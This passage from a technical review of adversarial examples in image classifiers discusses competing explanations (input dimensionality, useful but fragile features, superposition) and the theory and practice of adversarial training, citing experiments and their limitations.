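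This result is consistent with the earlier theorems, which apply to data that are more spread out. But it means that no one can conclude adversarial examples are inevitable for photographs without first measuring how photographs are distributed. The result also does not provide a general method for finding the robust classifier, so training could still fail to find one that exists.

Głuch and Urbanke (2019), in *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one*, had already derived the lowest error that any classifier can achieve against perturbations shorter than $\epsilon$ when two classes do not overlap. It equals the share of the data that one would have to remove to leave the classes $2\epsilon$ apart. The two spheres in the 2018 experiment are already 0.3 apart, so a classifier can avoid all errors for perturbations shorter than 0.15.

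Actually building a robust classifier is harder. Głuch and Urbanke's method starts with an accurate classifier and randomly divides the space into cells too small to contain points from both classes. It then gives each cell the label that the classifier assigns to most of the data there. An attacker can still push an image across the edge of a cell, and in high dimensions most points are close to an edge. The method's robustness guarantee therefore generally requires the gap between the classes to grow with the number of dimensions, unless the data fill only a low-dimensional region.

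*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (Garg, Sharan and colleagues, 2018) gave a simpler example of how separation helps. Suppose that points in the same cluster are at most $4\epsilon$ apart, while points in different clusters are at least $10\epsilon$ apart. If we link any two points less than $6\epsilon$ apart, each cluster becomes one connected group. Moving every point by less than $\epsilon$ cannot join two groups or split one, so a classifier can rely on which group a point belongs to.

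There is some evidence that real images of different classes are separated. Leaving out the digit 1, Goodfellow's closest pair of different MNIST digits is 0.76 apart in L-infinity distance. That is more than twice the usual perturbation budget of 0.3, so a classifier could label perturbed versions of those images correctly by copying the label of the nearest original. New images could still fall between the classes.

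### Does a larger image make a network easier to fool?

If high dimension causes adversarial examples, larger images should be easier to attack. Shafahi and colleagues tested this by enlarging MNIST digits, replacing each pixel with a block of identical ones. They proved that this does not change the basic limit on robustness. Doubling the width of the images doubles the L2 distance needed to fool every classifier, so the change per pixel stays the same. Networks with ordinary training still became easier to fool as the images grew, but networks trained on attacks followed the predicted pattern.

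The researchers also compared digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels with CIFAR-10 pictures, which have almost the same number of dimensions. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 were much easier to fool, whether or not their training included adversarial examples. The researchers attributed this to the greater variety of the CIFAR-10 pictures, which makes each class less concentrated.

Enlarging an image by copying its pixels adds dimensions but no detail. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) instead shrank large images to four sizes. They used three datasets: photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food, and AI-generated pictures that the network had to match to the program that made them. They trained 192 networks, covering every combination of dataset, image size, four network designs, and either ordinary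 training or one of three defences.

They first measured how tightly each class is packed by finding the volume of a box that contained all of its images, with sides aligned to the directions in which the images vary. The table gives the typical side length calculated from each volume, and the typical change per pixel value needed to fool the most robust network at each size on 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

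| Images | Side of the box, 32 pixels wide | Side of the box, 96 pixels wide | Change needed, 64 pixels wide | Change needed, 400 pixels wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 0.45 | 0.05 | 6.6/255 | 1.7/255 |
| Food | 0.44 | 0.10 | 4.5/255 | 1.9/255 |
| AI-generated pictures | 0.28 | 0.07 | 2.2/255 | 0.4/255 |

The boxes are tiny, and their sides get shorter as the images get larger. The density of each class is therefore so high that the inevitability theorem gives no guarantee for perturbations of the size real attacks use.

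The measurement has limits. To calculate a volume, the researchers needed more images than dimensions, so they produced at least 30,000 per class by flipping, rotating, cropping and otherwise altering the originals. The seed dataset had only 300 originals per class. They also stopped at 96 pixels, well below the size of the largest images they attacked. Finally, the boxes show how small each class is, but not how far apart the classes are. At 96 pixels, a box around all the classes had sides 1.3 to 1.8 times as long as those of a typical class's box. Over 27,648 dimensions, that makes its volume vastly larger, so each class fills only a minute part of it. But the small boxes could still overlap, and Pal and colleagues also require the classes to be well separated.

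Even so, larger images were easier to attack. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues reported that the mean squared change fell by a factor of about 6 to more than 20. Its square root, the typical change per value, fell by a factor of 2.4 to 4.8. The total L2 length of the perturbations still grew, from 2.9 to 4.6 for the seeds, but much less than the width of the images, which grew more than sixfold. These results fall between two cases. If the theorem's assumptions held with the same $U$ at every size, a fixed L2 length would be enough. If the extra pixels were only copies, the length would have to grow as fast as the width.

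So the theorems do not explain these results, although they predict the same trend. Another possible explanation is the way networks are built. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had earlier traced a similar effect to the random weights from which training starts, and found that it disappeared after strong enough training on attacks. In the 2026 experiments, the effect remained in networks trained on attacks, perhaps because the larger images contained new detail or because the training was less effective. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues left open whether geometry, the data or the design of the networks is responsible.

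They also found that forcing a particular wrong label takes fairly little extra change to the image. For food pictures at 64 pixels, the mean squared change was 3.6 times that of an untargeted attack, and at 400 pixels it was 2.6 times. The ratio also fell for the seeds as the pictures got larger, but not consistently for the AI-generated pictures.

### The dimension of what a network accepts

The theorems concern the dimension of the image space or of the data. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) proposed that adversarial examples depend instead on the dimension of the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to a class. If the set of images that a network calls "cat" extends in almost every direction, any picture of a dog will be close to some part of it.

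For CIFAR-10, they counted an image as confidently classified if the network gave the class a probability above 90%. To collect examples, they started from images of random noise and followed the gradient until the probability passed that mark. They then measured how many directions the resulting images vary in, using the participation ratio:

$$\frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2},$$

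where $\lambda_j$ is the variance in direction $j$. If the images vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10. If they vary in only two directions, with variances of 3 and 1, it is $16/10 = 1.6$, because one direction dominates.

For a standard network with 94.8% clean accuracy and no robust accuracy, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. It was about 250 for the most robust networks and about 10 for natural images of a single class. On ImageNet, the ratio was over 130,000 out of a possible 150,528 for a standard network and about 20 for natural images. CLIP is a model that matches images to text. The set of images that it matched strongly to a description of a bedroom had about as many dimensions as the set that it matched to a string of random letters.

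These numbers measure slightly different things. The figure for natural images describes the photographs in a dataset, while the figure for a network describes anything it accepts, including images that look like static. People also recognise cats in drawings and in photographs with added noise, so the set of images a person would call "cat" is larger than the set of cat photographs.

The method of collecting examples also affects the result. Each image starts as random noise, which already varies in every direction. If a network is easy to fool, a small change makes it confident, and the final image is still mostly noise. A fragile network will therefore tend to get a high figure. The images the standard network accepts do spread across nearly every direction, but this may be a result of its fragility as much as a cause.

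#### Correlation and cause

If the proposal is right, more robust networks should have lower-dimensional sets. Salvatore and colleagues tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks with a wide range of robust accuracy. The dimension fell as robust accuracy rose, and networks with lower-dimensional sets required larger changes to turn noise into a confidently classified image. The trends on ImageNet were similar.

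This is a correlation, and part of it probably results from how the examples were collected. Nobody had trained these networks specifically to lower the dimension, so the methods that made them robust could also have lowered the dimension, without the lower dimension causing any of the robustness.

The researchers' argument for a cause comes from a simplified model in which the set is a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in a $D$-dimensional space. One part of the squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid averages $(D-d)/6$, and the rest depends on the ellipsoid's size. With $D = 3{,}072$, the first part is about 510 when $d = 10$ but only 2 when $d = 3{,}060$. Raising the dimension brings the set closer to every image in this model, but a real network's set need not be an ellipsoid, and its position depends on the training data. A more direct test would be to train networks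 to have lower-dimensional sets by some means other than attacks and see whether they became more robust.

Most of the images collected from the most robust networks still looked like noise, but a few in the classes with the lowest dimensions, between 80 and 140, were recognisable as a horse, a dog and a deer. This hints that lower dimension may make the images more recognisable. Training can change this dimension, unlike the number of pixels in an image. If Salvatore and colleagues are right about the cause, adversarial examples result from how networks currently learn, and better training could remove them.

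## Do networks learn real patterns that people cannot see?

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed an explanation for why training might make networks sensitive to changes that mean nothing to people. They argued that photographs contain faint but real patterns that help predict the label, and that networks use them because training rewards only correct predictions. On this account, many adversarial changes fool the network by altering those patterns.

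### Useful but fragile features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry an animal looks. They shift each feature so that its average over all images is zero. Suppose the label $y$ is $+1$ for dogs and $-1$ for cats. A feature $f$ is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label, and robust if this remains true after the worst perturbation allowed:

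$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] > 0, \qquad \text{robust: } \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0,$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images. A useful, non-robust feature passes the first test and fails the second.

For example, suppose we have two measurements of each image. The first averages 1 for dogs and −1 for cats, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages 0.1 for dogs and −0.1 for cats, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The sign of the first identifies the animal correctly 84% of the time, and the sign of the second does so 98% of the time. If an attacker can change either measurement by 0.2, the first one's average for dogs falls only to 0.8, so its sign is still useful. The second one's average for dogs falls to −0.1, so its sign now usually indicates the wrong animal.

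The most accurate classifier for these data computes $x_1 + 40x_2$ and is right about 99% of the time. A typical dog at $(1, 0.1)$ scores 5, but lowering the second measurement by 0.2 drops the score to −3. Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundaries also put a large weight on a direction in which images hardly vary, but that direction carried no information about the class. In this example, the second measurement is the more informative of the two.

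### Training on wrong labels

To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues ran this experiment on CIFAR-10:

1. Train an ordinary network.
2. Choose a target class for each training image. In one version the target is random. In the other it is always the next class in the list, so that every dog gets the target "frog".
3. Alter the image with projected gradient descent (PGD), within an L2 budget of 0.5, so that the network assigns it to the target class.
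4. Label the altered image with the target class. To a person, it is now a picture of a dog with the label "frog".
5. Train a new network on these images and labels alone.
6. Test the new network on ordinary, unaltered test images with their correct labels.

If the perturbations exploited only quirks of the first network, training on them would not help the new network with real images. The table gives the new network's accuracy in the final step.

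| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, next class as target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The result on Restricted ImageNet is weaker evidence. That dataset groups 203 ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, and 118 of the 203 are dogs, so a network that always answered "dog" would score about 58% unless the researchers balanced the test set.

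In the version with random targets, a new network could still learn from robust features, a problem that Goh (2019) examined in *Robust Feature Leakage*. Suppose a robust, clearly visible feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attacker can shift it by 0.1. Random labels remove any link between the feature and the label, but the attack then shifts the feature slightly towards whichever label the image received, and a new network could learn from that shift. The other version avoids this problem because, for a cat labelled "dog", the feature falls only from 1 to 0.9. It still indicates "cat", so a network that relied on it would learn the wrong answer.

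Ilyas and colleagues also repeated the experiment with perturbations that were made for a robust network and so should contain few fragile patterns. When the targets were random, the new network still got 25.2% of the test images right, so some leakage probably did occur. When the target was always the next class, the new network got only 5.8% right and gave the next class for 65.5%, as expected if it had learned to call things that look like dogs "frogs". With next-class targets and perturbations made for an ordinary network, the new network got 43.7% right and gave the next class for 16.2%, so it had relied more on patterns people cannot see than on the visible animal.

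Eric Wallace of the Allen Institute for AI suggested instead that the second network was simply acquiring what the first had learned. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that this restated their own hypothesis, because the second network can do well on real photographs only if what it learned from the perturbations also occurs in real photographs. This seems right, so the two readings hardly conflict.

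### A dataset with fewer fragile features

If fragile features make networks vulnerable, removing them from the training images should make an ordinary network more robust. Nobody can list these features, so Ilyas and colleagues used a robust network, one already trained on attacks, to filter them out. For each training image, they took another image at random and changed its pixels until both images produced nearly the same output in the robust network's second-to-last layer, which supplies the inputs to its final linear classifier. They then gave the changed image the training image's label. The changed image should therefore contain the features that the robust network uses, while anything left over from the random image is unrelated to the label.

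They then trained a network on these images in the ordinary way, without attacks, and tested it on the original CIFAR-10 test set. As a control, they built a second dataset in the same way but used an ordinary network as the filter.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust, L2 budget 0.25 | Robust, L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, filtered by an ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
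| Ordinary, filtered by a robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| On attacks, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

Changing only the images raised robust accuracy from 4.5% to 48.2% at the smaller budget. Longer attacks, of up to 2,500 steps, hardly lowered that accuracy. So the data matter, and any explanation based only on network design or training method is incomplete. But the filtered images gave much less protection than training on attacks.

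Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, found a much wider gap under the L-infinity norm. At 8/255, their network trained on filtered images kept only 2.0% accuracy, compared with 61.6% for one trained on attacks. When they used the weaker network as a filter, the resulting images looked like those from an ordinary network. The weaker network had apparently still learned fragile features from images meant to be free of them.

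*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some fragile features respond to small patterns that look meaningless alone but are closely linked to the patterns behind robust features. If so, nobody can cleanly separate these fragile features from the robust ones.

### Why the same attack fools different networks

Goodfellow and colleagues had explained transfer by saying that different networks resemble the same linear classifier. Under the features account, which does not assume linearity, two networks trained on the same task learn the same faint patterns, so altering a pattern fools both. Networks trained on different images can also share a weakness, as networks trained on separate halves of MNIST did in 2013, because both sets of images contain the same patterns.

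Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five network designs on the relabelled images made with a ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from those images were also the ones that the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often. The account predicted this result, but five designs are too few to establish a rule.

### Attacks that teach nothing

In August 2019, the online journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper, with replies. The most direct challenge was Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, which describes an attack designed to avoid useful patterns. It minimises

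$$L(f,\,x+\delta,\,t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i,\,x+\delta,\,y),$$

where $L(f, x, y)$ is the loss of network $f$ on image $x$ with label $y$. The first term pushes the attacked network $f$ towards the wrong label $t$. The second keeps ten other networks $f_i$, trained from different random starts, on the correct label $y$. A pattern that all the networks use would fool the ten as well, so the attack has to find something peculiar to $f$.

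Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 and the next class as the target.

| Result | Ordinary PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Fools a newly trained network in the same way | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Network trained on the relabelled images gives the correct class | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Network trained on the relabelled images gives the next class | 40.4% | 75.9% |

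The new attack fooled its target network almost every time, but its perturbations rarely fooled other networks, and a new network trained on them learned nothing about real images. Adversarial examples of this kind are therefore bugs in one particular network.

Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile patterns to learn. Every image is all black or all white, with a little noise in each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is 1, a simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a deep network on 10,000 of these images until it fitted nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones. Changes of 0.01 per pixel then flipped its answer on almost every test image. The network had been robust after one pass through the data, before it fitted the wrong labels. Tanay and Griffin had seen something similar when their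 linear classifier fitted images of pure noise.

Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had meant to claim only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, although their title suggests that all do. Fixing the bugs would therefore still leave some adversarial examples. They added that Nakkiran's perturbations did not transfer between networks and that networks learned nothing useful from them, as their account of transfer predicts.

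Their reply to another point is less convincing. Nakkiran had suggested that ordinary PGD moves an image partly along useful patterns and partly in directions specific to the network. They answered that if only a little useful signal leaked in, new networks would have relied mainly on the visible animal, which theirs did not. But in Nakkiran's own PGD experiment, the network did rely more on the visible animal, with 40.4% for the next class and 23.7% for the correct one. How strongly a network relies on the hidden patterns evidently depends on the attack that made the images.

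#### A problem with the definition

Nakkiran called the formal definition of a non-robust feature vacuous, because for any robust feature one can construct a fragile one that agrees with it on all real data. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, made a related point by combining a useful, robust feature with a useless, fragile one. Tanay and Griffin's tilted score, $x_1 + 50x_2$, combines features this way. It counts as useful because it predicts the class, and as non-robust because a tiny change to the input can reverse its prediction, but all its useful information comes from $x_1$ and all its fragility comes from $x_2$.

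The relabelling result is evidence against tilting as the whole explanation, even though the definition does not separate the two cases. Attacking a tilted score mostly changes $x_2$. A network trained on the relabelled images could then learn either that $x_1$ means the opposite of what it really does, or that $x_2$ matters. Neither would help it with real images, so it could not have reached 43.7% accuracy.

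### How common is each kind?

Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how many successful attacks use shared patterns and how many exploit bugs. They first repeated the 2019 experiments and got similar results, with 62.0% accuracy for random targets and 33.4% for the next class. When they used Nakkiran's kind of attack, accuracy fell to 11.3% and 7.8%, about the same as guessing.

For the measurement itself, they trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starts and averaged their outputs. They compared this average on each image before and after the attack, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means a change as large as the typical difference between real images of the two classes. They treated low scores as a sign of a bug. This is the share of successful attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network that scored below 0.1:

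- 39.6% with a budget of 3/255
- 14.5% with a budget of 5/255
- 0.2% with a budget of 8/255

Weak attacks therefore often rely on bugs, while attacks at the usual budget almost always change something that other copies of the network also respond to. Nakkiran's attack shows that bugs exist at 8/255 too, but ordinary PGD does not specifically search for them.

The bugs also usually stopped working after small changes to the image. Crawford and colleagues flipped, cropped, rotated or recoloured the altered images, as they had done during training. The network still gave images from ordinary PGD the attacker's label 95% of the time, but it gave images from Nakkiran's kind of attack their original label 86% of the time.

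The two kinds may need different remedies. Sharpness-aware minimisation is a training method that looks for parameters whose loss stays low when the parameters change a little. At 3/255, it reduced the share of low scores from 39.6% to 16.2%. But the average change per pixel needed to alter the shared features stayed at 0.013, compared with 0.051 for a network trained on attacks.

The measure counts whatever fools several copies as a real pattern in the data. But the copies share a design and training images, so they could also share a mistake that predicts nothing. The percentages are best read as estimates of how many attacks transfer, which correlates with useful signal in these experiments but is not the same thing.

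### More features than dimensions

Another explanation concerns what happens inside the network, which the features account mostly leaves out. A layer's output is a point in a space with one dimension for each unit. Many researchers think that a network represents a feature, such as the presence of a wheel, as a direction in this space. A space with 20 dimensions has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks store many more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are not all at right angles.

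This works because any one image contains only a few of the features. The cost is interference, since activating one feature slightly activates those that overlap with it. If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and direction $v_i$, with length 1, the network's reading of feature $j$ is

$$a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_i \cdot v_j).$$

Suppose a network stores 100 features in 20 dimensions. The typical overlap $v_i \cdot v_j$ is at least about 0.2 in size, however the network arranges them. An ordinary picture without a wheel contains three other features at strength 1, whose overlaps with "wheel" are 0.2, 0.2 and −0.2, which add up to a false reading of 0.2. The network has learned to subtract 0.5 from the reading and set any negative result to zero, which removes the error.

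Now an attacker finds 50 unrelated features that each overlap with "wheel" by 0.2, and raises each one by only 0.1. The reading goes up by $50 \times 0.1 \times 0.2 = 1$, to 1.2. After the network subtracts 0.5, the reading is still 0.7, even though there is no wheel. This is the 2014 argument about many small changes adding up, applied to features inside the network instead of pixels. An attacker can repeat this at the next layer.

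#### Changing superposition in small networks

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested this on toy models that Nelson Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022. Each model compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units and is trained to reconstruct the original 100. Features can overlap more when they are rarely present, so the researchers controlled superposition by changing how often features appeared. They trained 30 models and attacked each with a perturbation a tenth as long as the average input. Models with more superposition were generally more vulnerable.

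The one exception was that vulnerability dropped when the models arranged their features in opposite pairs. This suggests that vulnerability depends on how features are arranged as well as how much they overlap.

Gorton and Lewis then tested the reverse direction by training new models on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs. These models were more robust and stored fewer features per dimension, so superposition and robustness each affected the other in the toy models. Changing how often features appear also changes the test inputs, but they argue that this should have weakened the trend.

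For a real image classifier, they could test only whether robustness affects superposition, not the reverse, because nobody knows how to adjust superposition in a full-sized network. They took versions of ResNet18, an ImageNet network, that had been trained against attacks of different strengths. They estimated superposition with sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a layer's output from a few features chosen from a large learned collection. More superposition should make this harder. The autoencoders rebuilt the layer outputs of the more robust networks more accurately, which suggests that those networks had less superposition.

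Gorton and Lewis could not think of another explanation for this result, but the features account supplies one. A network trained on attacks stops using many fragile patterns, so it may have fewer features to store. The training would then reduce superposition even if superposition had not caused the original weakness.

They also counted the autoencoder's active features. In the last group of layers, an average of 126 were active for clean images and 351 for images altered by PGD. This is consistent with an attack that works through many small interferences. But a one-step attack raised the average only to 128, so not every attack causes a large increase.

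#### Does superposition explain transfer?

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) calculated which perturbation should do the most damage to a small linear network with more classes than hidden dimensions. PGD found nearly the same perturbation, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97 (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). This agreement is weaker evidence for the role of superposition than it looks, because the predicted direction in a linear network is just the gradient of the gap between two scores, which PGD would follow with or without superposition.

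Stevinson and colleagues' result on transfer is more informative. The way features occur together in the data influences which ones a network places close to one another. As these patterns became more similar across the networks' training data, the share of attacks that transferred between the networks rose from 5% to 98%. Stevinson and colleagues also found the predicted structure in attacks on image classifiers with a deliberately narrow layer before the output. They concluded that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but is not necessary for vulnerability, and that it adds to explanations based on the data.

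### Where the two accounts disagree

Both accounts trace transfer to the training data, which determine either the patterns that networks learn or how networks pack them together. Both also predict that training on attacks will change which features a network stores. The accounts can both be true, since the features that a network packs together may themselves be fragile.

The two accounts differ over what a perturbation does. On the features account, turning a dog into a "frog" adds a faint pattern that real frogs have. On the superposition account, it activates many features that may have nothing to do with frogs and that affect the answer only because of how the original network stores them. The relabelling experiment is easier to explain on the features account. A new network trained on the altered images could learn to connect unrelated features with the label "frog", but this would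 help with real photographs only if real frogs also had those features. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the perturbations contain combinations of features that really are useful, which brings their explanation close to the features account it was meant to replace.

The accounts also differ on how much extra capacity would help. If interference is the main cause, a network with enough room to store its features separately should be much more robust, even after ordinary training on the same images. If fragile patterns are the main cause, extra room should help little, because the patterns would still predict the label and the network would still use them. Testing this requires a way to reduce superposition in a full-sized network without training it on attacks.

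Salvatore and colleagues object to the features account for a different reason. They argue that if fragile features were the only cause of adversarial examples, robust networks would simply ignore certain features. In their measurements, however, the whole set of images that a network confidently accepts has fewer dimensions when the network is robust. The objection has some force, because ignoring a pattern should let the accepted images vary more freely in that direction. But their method of collecting those images tends to give fragile networks a high dimension, which may explain part of the difference.

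## How robust has training on adversarial examples made image classifiers?

Adversarial training is the main practical defence that survived the attacks of 2017 to 2024. Engineers attack a network while it is still learning and train it to label the altered images correctly. Szegedy's group tried this in 2013, but their search for adversarial examples was too slow to use on a large scale. The one-step attack made the idea practical a year later. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network to minimise

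$$\tfrac{1}{2}L(x,\,y) + \tfrac{1}{2}L\big(x+\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(x,y)),\,y\big),$$

which gives equal weight to each digit and its altered version. They recalculated the perturbations throughout training, so the network always faced attacks on its current version.

On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.25, training on adversarial examples cut the error rate under the one-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with two kinds of random noise of up to the same size hardly helped, leaving error rates under the attack of 86.2% and 90.4%. Training on adversarial examples also slightly reduced the error rate on ordinary digits, from 0.94% to 0.84%.

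The 17.9% error rate probably understates the new network's weakness, because it comes from the same one-step attack that the network trained on. Digits altered to fool the original network fooled the new one 19.6% of the time, slightly more often than digits altered to fool the new network itself. The one-step attack must therefore have missed some adversarial examples.

### Training against the worst perturbation

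Mądry and colleagues put the goal into a single formula in 2017:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the allowed perturbation that raises the loss most for a fixed network and image. The defender's task is the outer minimization, choosing the parameters $\theta$ that make this worst-case loss as small as possible on average. If this average is close to zero, almost no image has an adversarial example within the budget, whatever attack someone tries.

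For a linear classifier with two classes, the one-step attack solves the inner problem exactly. If $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ and the score is $w \cdot x + b$, training then minimises the average of

$$\ln\Big(1+e^{-\left[y(w\cdot x+b)\,-\,\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|\right]}\Big).$$

In the earlier example with two measurements of each animal, the most accurate classifier computed $x_1 + 40x_2$. A typical dog at $(1, 0.1)$ scores 5, but with $\epsilon = 0.2$ the attacker can lower that by $0.2 \times 41 = 8.2$, to −3.2. A classifier that uses only $x_1$ gives the same dog a score of 1, which the attacker can lower only to 0.8. Training on the worst case therefore favours the second classifier, even though it makes more mistakes on unaltered measurements.

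A deep network has no such formula, so Mądry and colleagues approximated the inner maximum with projected gradient descent (PGD). For CIFAR-10, the training loop was:

1. Take a small batch of training images and add random noise within the budget of 8/255.
2. Run seven steps of PGD, each of size 2/255, against the current network.
3. Calculate how the loss on the altered images, with their original labels, changes with the network's parameters.
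4. Adjust the parameters slightly to lower that loss, then go on to the next batch.

Step 3 treats the perturbation as fixed, although changing the parameters also changes which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut. At the exact worst perturbation, a tiny change in the parameters changes the worst-case loss as much as it changes the loss on that one perturbed image. ReLU networks do not quite meet the theorem's conditions, and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, but the loss on attacked training images fell steadily in practice.

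Training on adversarial examples takes more computation than ordinary training, which passes each batch forward and backward through the network once. Every attack step adds another pass in each direction. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, put the computation for an update with a ten-step attack at nine times that of an ordinary update.

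Adversarial training also needs a larger network. A robust classifier has to give the same answer throughout the box of allowed perturbations around each training image, which can require a much more complicated boundary than separating the images alone. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some gave the same answer to every image, although ordinary training worked well on them. Their best CIFAR-10 network had layers ten times as wide as the standard version. It reached 45.8% accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack, but its accuracy on clean images was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training.

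### When one-step training gives false robustness

Training with one large step instead of seven small ones takes much less computation, but Mądry and colleagues found that when large perturbations were allowed, networks trained this way had no resistance to PGD. The one-step attack produces a very restricted set of perturbations, and a network can learn to handle only those. The attack also uses the correct label to calculate the perturbation, so it contains a clue to the label. A network that learns to use this clue can do well on attacked images without becoming robust, a problem known as label leaking.

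This explanation fits Qin's experiments, in which networks trained with one or two attack steps had a jagged loss and no accuracy under a strong attack. The problem is less severe when the perturbation budget is small, because the loss is then often close enough to linear for one step to find nearly the same perturbation as PGD.

One-step training can work if engineers watch for a distinctive failure called catastrophic overfitting. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists a fast training method from 2020 at 43.21% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, not far below Mądry's network. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) describes that method as a version of one-step training, and notes that its inventors also saw this failure in one-step training and named it.

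### Why robustness takes more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 until it classified essentially all its training images correctly under attack. Most of that robustness did not carry over to new images. The network classified about 87% of unaltered test images correctly, but only 47% under attack.

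They explained this with a simple model in which each class is a cloud of points around a centre. Suppose each example has 10,000 features. In one class, each feature averages either +1 or −1, in a fixed pattern, and the other class has the opposite pattern. Every feature also has random noise with a standard deviation of 5, so a single feature is almost useless for telling the classes apart.

A learner with one labelled example can use that example's features as the weights of a linear classifier. On a new example, the shared pattern contributes about 10,000 to the score and the noise typically about 2,600, so the classifier is right more than 99.9% of the time. But the weights are mostly noise, with an average size of about 4. An attacker who shifts each feature by 0.5 can change the score by about 20,000, which makes nearly every answer wrong.

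If the learner instead averages 25 labelled examples, the noise in each weight falls from 5 to 1, and the average size of the weights falls to about 1.17. The same attack then changes the score by only about 5,800, so the classifier is nearly always right.

Schmidt and colleagues proved that, in this model, the number of examples needed for robustness grows like $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of features. A single example is enough for good clean accuracy however large $d$ is. No learning method can reduce the number needed for robustness by more than a logarithmic factor.

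The number of training examples needed depends on the kind of data. In a second model, every feature is exactly +1 or −1, much as most MNIST pixels are either black or white. A classifier can round each altered feature back to the nearer of the two values, which removes a small perturbation completely, so one example is again enough. Adding this rounding to MNIST networks greatly reduced the number of training images they needed. This helps explain why robustness on MNIST came much sooner than on CIFAR-10.

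### Why robustness can cost clean accuracy

More data would not help if the most accurate classifier is fragile. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) described a classification problem where this happens. Suppose one strong feature distinguishes dogs from cats correctly 95% of the time, and 10,000 weak features each average 0.03 for dogs and −0.03 for cats, with a standard deviation of 1. The mean of the weak features has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign identifies the animal correctly 99.9% of the time.

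An attacker who can change each feature by 0.06 can move the mean of each weak feature for dogs from 0.03 to −0.03, which is the normal mean for cats. A classifier that relies on the weak features is then wrong 99.9% of the time, but one that relies on the strong feature is still right 95% of the time, because a change of 0.06 is far too small to reverse that feature.

No classifier can combine the two advantages. An attacked dog usually has a dog-like strong feature and cat-like weak ones, which makes it look just like one of the 5% of cats whose strong feature is misleading. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy must get at least four-fifths of those unusual animals right, so it must also call at least four-fifths of such attacked dogs "cat". In general, if the strong feature is right with probability $p$ and the clean error rate is $\delta$, robust accuracy is at most

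$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

With $p = 0.95$, this bound is $19\delta$, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76%.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the altered points in this model are not proper adversarial examples. After the attack, the features taken together make "cat" the more probable answer, so a classifier that outputs "cat" is making the best possible guess. This is true of the model, but people decide the right label for a photograph, and they may not notice the weak features at all. For photographs, then, the model describes a real conflict between matching a dataset's statistics and matching human judgement.

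#### Choosing a point on the trade-off

Engineers can choose how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error under attack into two parts. One is the ordinary error rate, and the other is the share of images that the network gets right but that lie within $\epsilon$ of its decision boundary. Their method, TRADES, minimises a sum with a term for each part:

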